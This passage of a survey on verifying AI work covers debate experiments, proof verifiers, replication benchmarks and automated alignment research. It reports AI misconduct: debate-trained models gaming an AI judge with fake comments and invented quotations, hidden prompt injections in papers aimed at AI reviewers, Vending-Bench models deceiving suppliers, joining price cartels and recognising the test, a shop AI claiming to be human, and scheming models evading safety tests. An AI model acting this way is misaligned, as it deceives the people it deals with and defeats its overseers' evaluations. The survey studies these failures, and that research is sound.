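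The proofs also do not yet provide a training method. The computation the estimator needs may grow very quickly with the number of subclaims. Going from five to ten subclaims per round multiplies the proven upper limit on that computation by about 65,000. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructs it with a procedure that needs the right answers. The guarantee holds on average across questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. In July 2026 the researchers corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

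*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the method on an online forum for alignment researchers. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but replied that it should not change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments much. The original difficulty was telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and the new rules avoid it by rejecting both when they are unstable. Barnes's reply seems right, because the protocol protects the judge from being fooled but does not help the judge recognize good work that depends on a long, fragile argument.

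### Human judges

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge hears no opposing side. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes an early experiment with competitive debaters from New York University. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. They did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

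The size of debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how the experiment chooses the answer the consultant argues for. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the experiments favoring debate assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. A company that asks an AI model for advice normally gets the answer the model rates best, so consultancy may work better in practice than in these tests.

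Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the arguments. The researchers recruited no experts and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a wrong belief about the general topic.

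| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and took a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains from debate were statistically significant, but a single judge still did only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Judges who read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic improved from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which could easily be luck. The study is good evidence that debate can correct some false beliefs, but much weaker evidence that a person could rely on a debate to accept work in an unfamiliar field. Barnes has argued that experiments should test whether judges become highly reliable, instead of whether they beat a baseline by a significant margin.

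### Weaker models as judges

Carro and colleagues found no consistent gain from debate when AI models were the judges. In the simplest setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although the drop was not quite statistically significant. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and could be misled more often. When identical AI judges discussed a case as a group, those in the minority switched from the right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. In groups of different models, they more often switched to the right answer.

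*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates what determines whether debate helps. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer form of consultancy because the model never had to argue for an answer it believed was false. The score is the average of the F1 for recognizing right solutions and the F1 for recognizing wrong ones.

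| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested what the critic said. In the bottom two rows, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and once a critic had spoken, the judge checked the solution much less often and treated the critic's opinion as something to summarize. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. After adding mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they concluded that the judge must also be above a certain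 level of ability for debate to help.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the later exchanges made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough when the judge can test it. In the three pairs where debate helped, it cut the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the share of right ones it rejected. If a critic could do the same for market studies, a verifier that accepts 20 percent of bad studies might accept only 10 percent. If 30 of every 100 studies are good, about a fifth of the approved studies would then be bad, instead of a third. But the judges in the experiment could test a critique by working through an example, and few objections to a market study are that easy to test.

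A very weak judge may do better if the two models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models worked through their disagreement step by step and gave the judge the result. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3 percent on average for the weakest judge, but lowered it by 3.7 and 2.8 percent for stronger ones. The researchers suggest that a weak judge finds an agreed solution easier to verify, while a stronger one learns from the conflict. But cooperation does not protect the judge when both models make the same mistake.

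### Debate as a training reward

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, and the most encouraging recent results come from using it that way. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve it.

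At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate with a stronger model and harder tasks in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge's verdict is the reward. They trained a model on competition-style math problems with a smaller model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. In one setup, the judge read only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic that attacked the solution, and the critic's reward rose as the solver's fell.

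Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by adding comments to its solutions that looked like the judge's own. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less accurate. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training with the answer key reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

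The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with limits, critics used bold text and capital letters to demand that the judge reject a solution. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before its verdict, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy. Replies made no difference with the stronger judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding about later exchanges.

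In another test, the researchers trained the critic against fixed solutions, using the correct answers. The critic learned to identify accurately whether a solution was right when that was its task, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. A critic may therefore be able to detect that a solution is wrong but unable to convince a weak judge.

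In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the method can work even if the critic is dishonest. Developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training, so the critic's attacks only need to make that answer better. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win. Two models that already shared a hidden goal could cooperate to mislead the judge. People could not grade most of these debates, since a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to do the grading, while people write the rules and audit a sample of the results.

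### Questions without an agreed answer

All of these accuracy figures come from questions with known answers. Even *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which recruited judges with strong beliefs about Covid-19 and climate change, used factual claims. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound reasoning to be much harder for a judge to spot on subjective questions. They also graded solutions only on the final answer, so their results do not show whether debate improves the reasoning behind it.

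The theory has a similar limit. It treats the human judge's verdict on the smallest claims as the truth, so debate can answer larger questions correctly only if the judge gets the small ones right. An argument about plumbing in the market study might narrow to whether the machine fits the taps in most rented kitchens, which a survey could answer. But it might narrow to whether losing a fifth of the likely buyers is a good enough reason not to launch, and then the judge's appetite for risk would decide the winner.

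On subjective questions, the outcome of a debate may depend heavily on what the judge already believed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested such questions with an AI judge and found that the judge's prior beliefs played a significant role. Debaters were also more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If both debaters have learned from similar sources that compact appliances sell well in Germany, the one that has to oppose the launch may argue badly, and the judge could then overrate the case for it.

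Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose studying tasks without clear answers by training a model with a weak judge and evaluating the results with a more powerful model that plays no part in the training. This would show whether the trained model had learned to fool the weak judge, but not whether the more powerful model's own judgments were correct.

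## Checking open-ended research

A stronger model can grade a weaker one only while a stronger one exists. In new research, the most capable model available may have done the work itself, and there is no answer key because nobody knew the result beforehand. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes small language models 5 percent better at arithmetic. A reader who wants to rely on this has four separate questions:

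| Question | In this example | Usual check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | The method caused the gain and the comparison was fair | A proof checker in mathematics, otherwise an audit of the argument, data and code | 12 hours for a conference reviewer, 1 to 5 hours for an AI check of a proof |
| Does it reproduce? | Another team gets a similar gain | Rerunning the code or rebuilding the experiment | Hours to days of computing, plus the time to judge the result |
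| Is it new? | Nobody has published the method before | A literature search and a specialist's memory | Hours, though a search can always miss something |
| Does it matter? | Other developers use the method or learn from it | What people do with the result | Months to years |

The time for AI checks is an estimate from Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Liu is a Stanford mathematician who helped build one such checker.

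A result can do well on one question, such as whether it is correct, and badly on another, such as whether it settles what experts care about. Liu's notes contain several examples from mathematics. In July 2026 Alpöge, of Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. The proof checker Isabelle confirmed it within a day. But it works only in three or more dimensions, and experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

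Novelty is harder to confirm. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and one of them turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. In August, after OpenAI released AI solutions to ten open problems, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work, a possibility that no literature search could have settled.

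"Reproduce" can also mean several things. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) sorts checks by depth. Running the original code shows only that the supplied files produce the reported numbers. The code for the arithmetic method, for example, might give the same 5 percent because it still contains the bug that caused it. Redoing the analysis with the same data and procedure tests whether the published description is enough to get the result. Replication tests the finding on newly collected evidence.

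### From formal proof to a model's own opinion

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys "AI scientists," agents that carry out research and often write the paper as well. It ranks the checks available in different fields by whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right.

| Rank | Check | Example |
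|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving |
| 2 | Tests that run the work | Coding |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | Automated laboratories |
| 4 | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| 5 | A score that stands in for the real goal | Agents that keep rerunning experiments to raise a benchmark score |
| 6 | Human expert judgment | Research by people and AI together |
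| 7 | Agreement among agents, or their logs | Teams of agents |
| 8 | The model's own judgment | A model grading its own kind of work |

Ding and colleagues base their ranking on argument rather than measurement, and it works best for judging correctness. They put a stand-in score above a human expert because the agent can mislead a person, but an agent can also learn to exploit a fixed score in training, as the experiments with rubrics showed. The ranking does not apply to whether a result matters, since a proof checker cannot determine that.

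Ding and colleagues read the full papers on 24 AI scientist systems to find out what outsiders can check. They found that 83 percent of the systems release their code, but only 38 percent release the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) or run records needed to reproduce a run. For about two thirds of the systems, the papers explain how the reported results were selected, and for 38 percent they describe a check of novelty.

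Reported results can mislead because an agent can quickly try many ideas and select the ones that appear to work. Suppose a useless training method looks 5 percent better by luck in one run out of 20. An agent that tries 20 useless methods has a 64 percent chance of at least one apparent success. The code for that success would run and produce the reported number, so a reader would also need the records of the other 19 runs to see how weak the evidence is.

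Nine of the 24 systems use their results to choose the next experiment. In seven, the feedback comes from an internal score or an automatic reviewer. For the eighth, Ding and colleagues found no evidence of the loop beyond the developers' claim. The ninth is CAMEO, a materials-discovery system that uses a physical measurement to help choose the next experiment. It dates from 2020, before agents used language models, so no system in the survey from the language-model era has an externally validated check inside its loop.

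ChatBattery comes close, since its developers made the battery material it proposed. They did so only at the end, so lab tests could rule out the final candidate but could not correct the steps that led to it. An early mistake could have misdirected every later step.

One person labeled the systems, and a second labeled ten of them from the abstracts alone. The two agreed on 90 percent of the labels for released materials, but on only 60 percent for novelty checks and 50 percent for the degree of autonomy. The gap between releasing code and releasing seeds is therefore much better supported than the exact share of systems that check novelty. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs.

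Even when a system checks novelty, the check may be weak. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment by Si and colleagues in which language-processing experts and an AI agent wrote research ideas, and reviewers rated them without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel, but AI judges agreed poorly with the reviewers. In a follow-up, Si and colleagues carried out the ideas, and those with high novelty ratings did not hold up. Rating each idea separately can also miss repetition across the set, because a thousand ideas may each differ from past papers and still be variations on a handful of templates.

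### Rejecting wrong proofs without losing right ones

Mathematics is a good place to test verifiers for open-ended work because experts can settle whether a proof is right even if it hasn't been translated into Lean. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSVerify, a verifier for proofs in ordinary language. It is designed for settings where experts with little time make the final decision.

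Right proofs of hard problems are rare, so accuracy is a poor measure here. If one proof in 50 is right, a verifier that rejects everything is 98 percent accurate and useless. Nie and colleagues instead fix the largest share of right proofs that the verifier may reject, such as 5 percent, and then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. They call this one-sided verification. If *p* is the share of proofs that are right, F the false-positive rate and N the false-negative rate, the experts have to read this many proofs, on average, for each right one that reaches them:

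1 + (1 − *p*)F/(*p*(1 − N))

With no verifier and one right proof in 50, they read 50. OSVerify tries to lower F in four steps:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts and each part into two more, unless a part is already small enough.
2. It looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in each part, always with the full text available.
3. A validator examines each proposed error 16 times, each time calling it unreal, minor or substantial.
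4. The program takes the error that the validator most often called substantial. If the share of such verdicts reaches a set threshold, it rejects the proof.

The design relies on the idea that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find, which Christiano also defended against Wentworth. Nie and colleagues tested this on research-level proofs. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the same model scored 0.68 judging whole proofs and 0.90 judging proposed errors.

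The next table shows the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5 percent of the right ones. All three methods used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Nie and colleagues chose a fairly weak model in order to imitate research too hard for the verifier to do itself.

| Method | University competition | Other competition problems | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
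| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Taking more votes on the whole proof soon stopped helping. Based on the research figures, if one proof in 50 is right, experts would read about 34 proofs for each right one after voting, 23 after OSVerify, and 20 after OSVerify with the trained validator. These methods would save experts a lot of reading, but most of the proofs they read would still be wrong.

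The test on research problems included only 35 correct proofs, so a 5 percent limit on false rejections allows only one. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same proofs they used to measure the results. A mathematician with a new batch of proofs would have to set the threshold beforehand and might reject more correct proofs or accept more incorrect ones.

OSVerify has also found errors in real research when running on stronger models. It reported a mistake in each of 11 OpenAI papers on major problems, and experts confirmed all 11. Liu describes a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks by leading models found nothing wrong with the proof, but OSVerify found an error and suggested repairs. Its builders chose to report these cases, which do not show how many errors it missed or how many false alarms it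 raised.

The main conclusions of the 11 papers survived the corrections, so a verifier that rejected the papers outright would have discarded 11 useful results. For a research paper, a list of specific errors is often more helpful than an accept-or-reject verdict.

### Why a weak verifier ruins a long run

Wrong proofs do more damage when agents build on them. In Danus, another system that Liu helped develop, agents share a collection of proved facts, and a verifier decides which facts enter it. In one run of about five days, the collection grew to 3,157 facts, in chains up to 54 steps long. The final proof used 499 of them.

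If one accepted fact in 1,000 is false and the errors are independent, the chance that all 499 are true is about 61 percent. If one in 100 is false, the chance is below 1 percent. A false fact can also spread quickly, since agents can use it to prove other false statements. The verifier may accept these because each follows correctly from facts it has already accepted. Liu compares this to an attack that overloads a computer with useless requests.

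A newer system, Pharos, gives stronger models fewer and harder facts to prove. In one run it proved 273 facts, and the final proof used four of them. If one fact in 100 is false, the chance that all four are true is about 96 percent, though harder facts are probably harder to check. Liu suggests spending more computing power on verification as the agents produce more, but warns that combining Pharos with OSVerify may be very expensive.

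### Replicating published papers

Some benchmarks test whether agents can repeat published experimental results. *PaperBench* (2025), from OpenAI, gives an agent a machine learning paper to reproduce by writing all the code from scratch. The benchmark runs the code, and an AI judge marks it against a rubric written with the help of the paper's authors. The best agent in the original test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not outperform PhD researchers who tried some of the papers. It scored 21.0 percent on average, a result that is now long out of date.

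*PaperBench* reports that a human expert can need tens of hours to grade one attempt, and that its best AI judge reached an F1 of 0.83 against expert grades. That judge ran on o3-mini, an old model, so a current one would probably do better. But AI grading still costs money. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that a full evaluation on the benchmark's 20 papers costs about $832, or $42 a paper, which limits how often researchers can repeat it.

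Later benchmarks differ in how much they leave the agent to work out. *NatureBench* (2026) describes FIRE-Bench, which gives agents only a broad question from a published paper and checks whether they rediscover its finding. *NatureBench* itself tests whether coding agents can match the best results in papers from the Nature family of journals. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) extends replication to the social and behavioral sciences.

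All of these tests depend on someone having done the research already. The original researchers can say which details a replication must get right, and the grader can compare the new numbers with the old ones. An agent that tests the arithmetic method for the first time has no such reference. A good replication score shows that the agent can carry out a known experiment, but it does not show that the agent's own new claims are right.

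*Into the Unknown* (2026) uses open scientific problems and tests the grading against experts' criticisms of the agents' work. It measures how many of those criticisms the rubric covers, and how often the automatic grader agrees with the expert on those it covers. For example, if a rubric covered 60 percent of the criticisms and the grader agreed with the experts on 80 percent of those, the grading would match the experts on only 48 percent of their criticisms.

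### AI reviewers and the flood of papers

Agents can now produce papers faster than one person can review them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) describes one system that wrote papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If each review took 12 hours, one person would need 1,200 hours to review those 100 papers, more than five times as long as the system took to write them.

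AI reviewers could help if they noticed serious errors. Zong and Zhang cite two benchmarks that test this, SPOT and FLAWS, and conclude that automatic systems still miss many. Nie and colleagues note that AI checkers find expert-confirmed errors in published papers but also report many errors that don't exist. These systems can point an expert to places worth checking, but their approval is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

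Several AI reviewers missed the error in the Manin proof in all 12 rounds of review. If each round had an independent 30 percent chance of catching it, all 12 would miss it only about 1 percent of the time. The error may have been unusually hard to see, or the reviewers may have shared a blind spot.

AI reviewers are also open to manipulation. Kong and colleagues warn that AI reviews can be well written but too lenient. Ding and colleagues say that models tend to prefer writing like their own, so an AI scientist that keeps the drafts its own reviewer likes can raise its score without improving its research. An author can also hide instructions to the reviewer in white text on a white page. Detecting such text protects a shared collection of results only if it catches every case, since later agents may build on a single fabricated paper that gets through.

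Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily solve this. In work that Ding and colleagues discuss, Wang and Wang had people give a coding agent feedback based only on the program's visible output, and the agent never completed a full task. It made progress again once the feedback drew on the code itself. Likewise, someone who reads only the finished paper may miss a mistake in the experiment's code.

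The strain on human checking is clearest at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast one person could write papers, and that AI tools have put that limit in doubt. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, and Gault (2026) reports that moderators were struggling to keep up.

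On October 1 arXiv limited every author to two new submissions a month, which it calls a stopgap while it improves its tools. Its volunteer moderators screen papers but do not referee them. Giving every September submission a single 12-hour review would have taken about 484,000 hours, roughly a month's work for 3,000 people.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the growth of the scientific record depend on how much time moderators have, even though AI tools let scientists do good research faster. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports that the cap has sharpened the debate over how to protect the quality of the literature. The submission figures do not show how much of the growth is poor work. But the cap applies regardless of a paper's quality, which suggests that arXiv has no easy and reliable way to tell weak submissions from strong ones.

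Researchers who test a lemma or run someone's code usually keep the result private. To make better use of these checks, Zong and Zhang propose a shared record that links each one to a specific claim and version of a paper and shows how thorough the check was. Contributors would submit their own judgments before seeing anyone else's, and the system would direct experts to important claims that nobody has examined. The idea has not been tried, so it is unclear whether busy researchers would contribute.

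### Can people rely on AI research into alignment?

Disagreement about checking is sharpest in research on AI alignment, because developers hope to have AI systems do much of it. Leike's case for this plan assumed that people can evaluate such research more easily than they can do it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks this depends on how people evaluate the research, and describes three cases:

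- **Number-go-up:** Researchers try to improve a measurable score, such as how rarely a model deceives its users.
- **Normal science:** Experts judge experiments, explanations and mathematics, often by testing predictions on new data.
- **Conceptual research:** No experiment or proof can settle the question, so people have to rely mainly on thinking about it, as in philosophy.

Carlsmith is optimistic about number-go-up work and normal science, which include much of alignment research, because people have a good record of judging both. Their record in philosophy and in predicting the future is much worse. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose judgment an AI doing this research would have to satisfy.

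Some evidence supports optimism about measurable work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on problems with public benchmarks, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods could outperform ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. But the researchers submitted one-shot ideas, so the comparison does not show how well they would have done with time to test and revise them. The benchmarks are also only proxies for the real goal, and the paper contrasts this work with alignment problems that are hard to supervise.

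Carlsmith suggests judging conceptual work by its process as well as its output. Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote and reviewed it. For an AI researcher, similar evidence would come from tasks that people can check. A developer could train a model on easy physics problems, test it on medium ones, and use the result to predict its performance on problems too hard to grade. Carlsmith also expects automated experiments to improve debate and other aids to human judgment, which could then help with conceptual work. These methods would only need to work for research at the level of top human experts, which is easier to judge than the work of a superintelligent system.

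Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automating alignment research could fail even if the AIs doing it are not trying to sabotage it. They are concerned about the final estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Developers cannot safely test this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to infer it from substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and decide how much those substitutes show.

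Assessors also have to combine the evidence, and they can get this wrong even when every individual result is right. Suppose five tests each have a 20 percent chance of missing a scheming model. If their failures are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If instead there is a 10 percent chance that the model can recognize all five as tests and behaves well on each, each test can still have an overall miss rate of 20 percent, but all five miss the model about one time in ten. An assessor who overlooked this shared weakness would understate the risk by a factor of about 300.

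Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why such errors could be harder to notice in research done by AI. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. AI agents built from the same model are likely to share mistakes, some of which may look strange to people. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The people who hope to correct the errors may also face far more evidence than they can read.

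Other sciences recover from bad judgment because later experiments expose it. Physicists believed for decades that an invisible substance carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get this chance, since the first sign of an overconfident safety assessment could be a dangerous model already in use. Carlsmith largely accepts this difference. If flawed AI research spoils an attempt to make a model more capable, the developer can usually try again.

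A commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. Developers can eventually measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue or other objective figures, but they must rely on fallible human judgment to assess alignment. This argument is about the final goals of the research, so individual alignment experiments could still have clear results.

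Carlsmith and his critics both expect AI to do well on alignment work that can be reliably measured, and both consider human judgment of conceptual work weak. They disagree about whether developers can solve this problem in time. Bowkis and colleagues consider the same two solutions as Carlsmith, better aids to human judgment and skills that carry over from easier tasks, but think neither is ready. Their co-author Geoffrey Irving helped invent AI debate, but the group doubts that existing forms of debate can handle pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses.

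The physics test could provide useful evidence only if moving from medium to hard problems resembles moving from easy to medium ones. That assumption is weakest for conceptual research, where a model might learn to write arguments that experts like without becoming better at finding the truth. Developers could test models on old scientific disputes that later evidence settled, but the models' training data would probably include the outcomes.

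## Checking business and strategy decisions

Most companies survive a bad decision, so they can judge it by its results, whereas a flawed safety assessment may come to light only through a disaster. Sales and profits are also what the company cares about, and confident prose in a study does not change them. But they are a poor check on a decision because they come late, depend on luck and rivals, and don't show what the rejected option would have achieved.

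### What one result can prove

A company that learns only from its own product launches can count the bad ideas it accepted, but it can't tell how many good ones it rejected. A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that the company chooses well, since it could avoid failed launches entirely by launching nothing.

Even when there is a result, it is weak evidence of whether the study was good. Suppose that launches succeed 60 percent of the time after a good market study and 40 percent after a bad one. If the company judges each study by whether the launch succeeded, its false-positive and false-negative rates are both 40 percent. J, the strength of the signal, is then 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, compared with 0.7 for the imperfect reader in the first market-study example. If 30 percent of all studies are good, a successful launch raises the chance that its study was good to only 39 percent.

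People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what could have been known when it was made, a habit called outcome bias. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein observe in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that business books celebrate successful leaders who trusted their gut, although many of them owe their success more to luck than to genius. If 1,000 managers each make five yes-or-no decisions by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will be right every time, and some of those will conclude that they have unusually good judgment.

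### How many launches it would take

Averaging over many decisions removes the luck. How many a company needs depends on how large the difference between two strategies is compared with the ordinary variation in results. Statisticians measure this variation with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a result from the average. The number of independent trials needed for each strategy is about

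*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the strategies, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

Suppose profits from a product launch have a standard deviation of 5 million euros, and one strategy for choosing products earns an average of 1 million euros more per launch than another. That difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so the company would need 392 launches with each strategy to detect it reliably. After one launch with each, the better strategy is ahead only 56 percent of the time. The table assumes four launches a year.

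| Extra profit per launch | *d* | Launches needed with each strategy | Years needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million euros | 0.1 | 1,568 | 784 |
| 1 million euros | 0.2 | 392 | 196 |
| 2.5 million euros | 0.5 | 63 | 32 |
| 5 million euros | 1.0 | 16 | 8 |

In practice the company would need even more, because launches are not independent. One recession can sink a whole year's products.

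### Experiments on small decisions

An online shop can get enough trials to check a pricing decision within days. It shows each visitor one of two prices at random. If 2 percent of visitors buy at one price and 2.5 percent at the other, the shop needs about 13,800 visitors per price to detect the difference, which takes a week with 4,000 visitors a day. The season and rivals' offers affect both groups alike, so earnings from one group show what the shop would have earned by charging the other group the same price. If the shop still picks the wrong price, it can change it back.

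Such a test measures only what happens that week. A discount can win the test and still lose money if customers learn to wait for the next one.

Tests also lose power as the decision being tested gets bigger. To see whether the dishwasher takes sales from its other products, the company could launch it in 10 of 20 similar cities. That test would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least 1.25 standard deviations. Comparing each city's sales with its sales the year before would remove some of the variation. A merger gives the company only one trial, with no comparison group, and usually can't be reversed.

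### Simulated businesses

A simulation can repeat the same business year many times, which is impossible in reality. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by letting them run businesses, gives a model $500 to operate a simulated vending machine for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices, and handle failed deliveries and refund requests. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

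In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515 (±$1,074). Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (±$2,094) and the older Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 (±$1,181). GPT-6 Astra's lead is well outside these margins, but the gap between the two Claude models could easily be due to chance, even after five simulated years each. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the benchmark, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's balance.

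The final balance on Vending-Bench is an objective score, but it doesn't measure how the model earned the money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. All three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed on. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Real suppliers might stop delivering or sue. Training on the final balance would reinforce any of these habits that increased it.

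An honest model can look worse by the same measure. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 performed worse than earlier Claude models but showed none of their deception. It still took part in price cartels, though less than they did.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the simulation. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in a simulated year of running a vending machine. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. It also knew it was in a test and recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a fixed price sensitivity and base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it took customer complaints for test questions. It was partly right, since the benchmark's description mentions suppliers who cheat or go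 out of business. Its result is therefore poor evidence of how it would run a real vending machine.

### Real businesses run by AI

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, it quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run an office vending business.

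In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper more tools, such as customer-tracking software, and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, legal problems and manipulation by people remained.

The profits show that the new setup worked better, but not why. Anthropic changed the models, tools and locations over the same months, kept adjusting the design, and did not run the old shopkeeper alongside the new one. A company could not tell from these figures whether the customer software was worth its price.

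A single result is more informative when the failure is extreme. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the model into giving away its entire stock. That one case is enough to show bad management without repeated trials.

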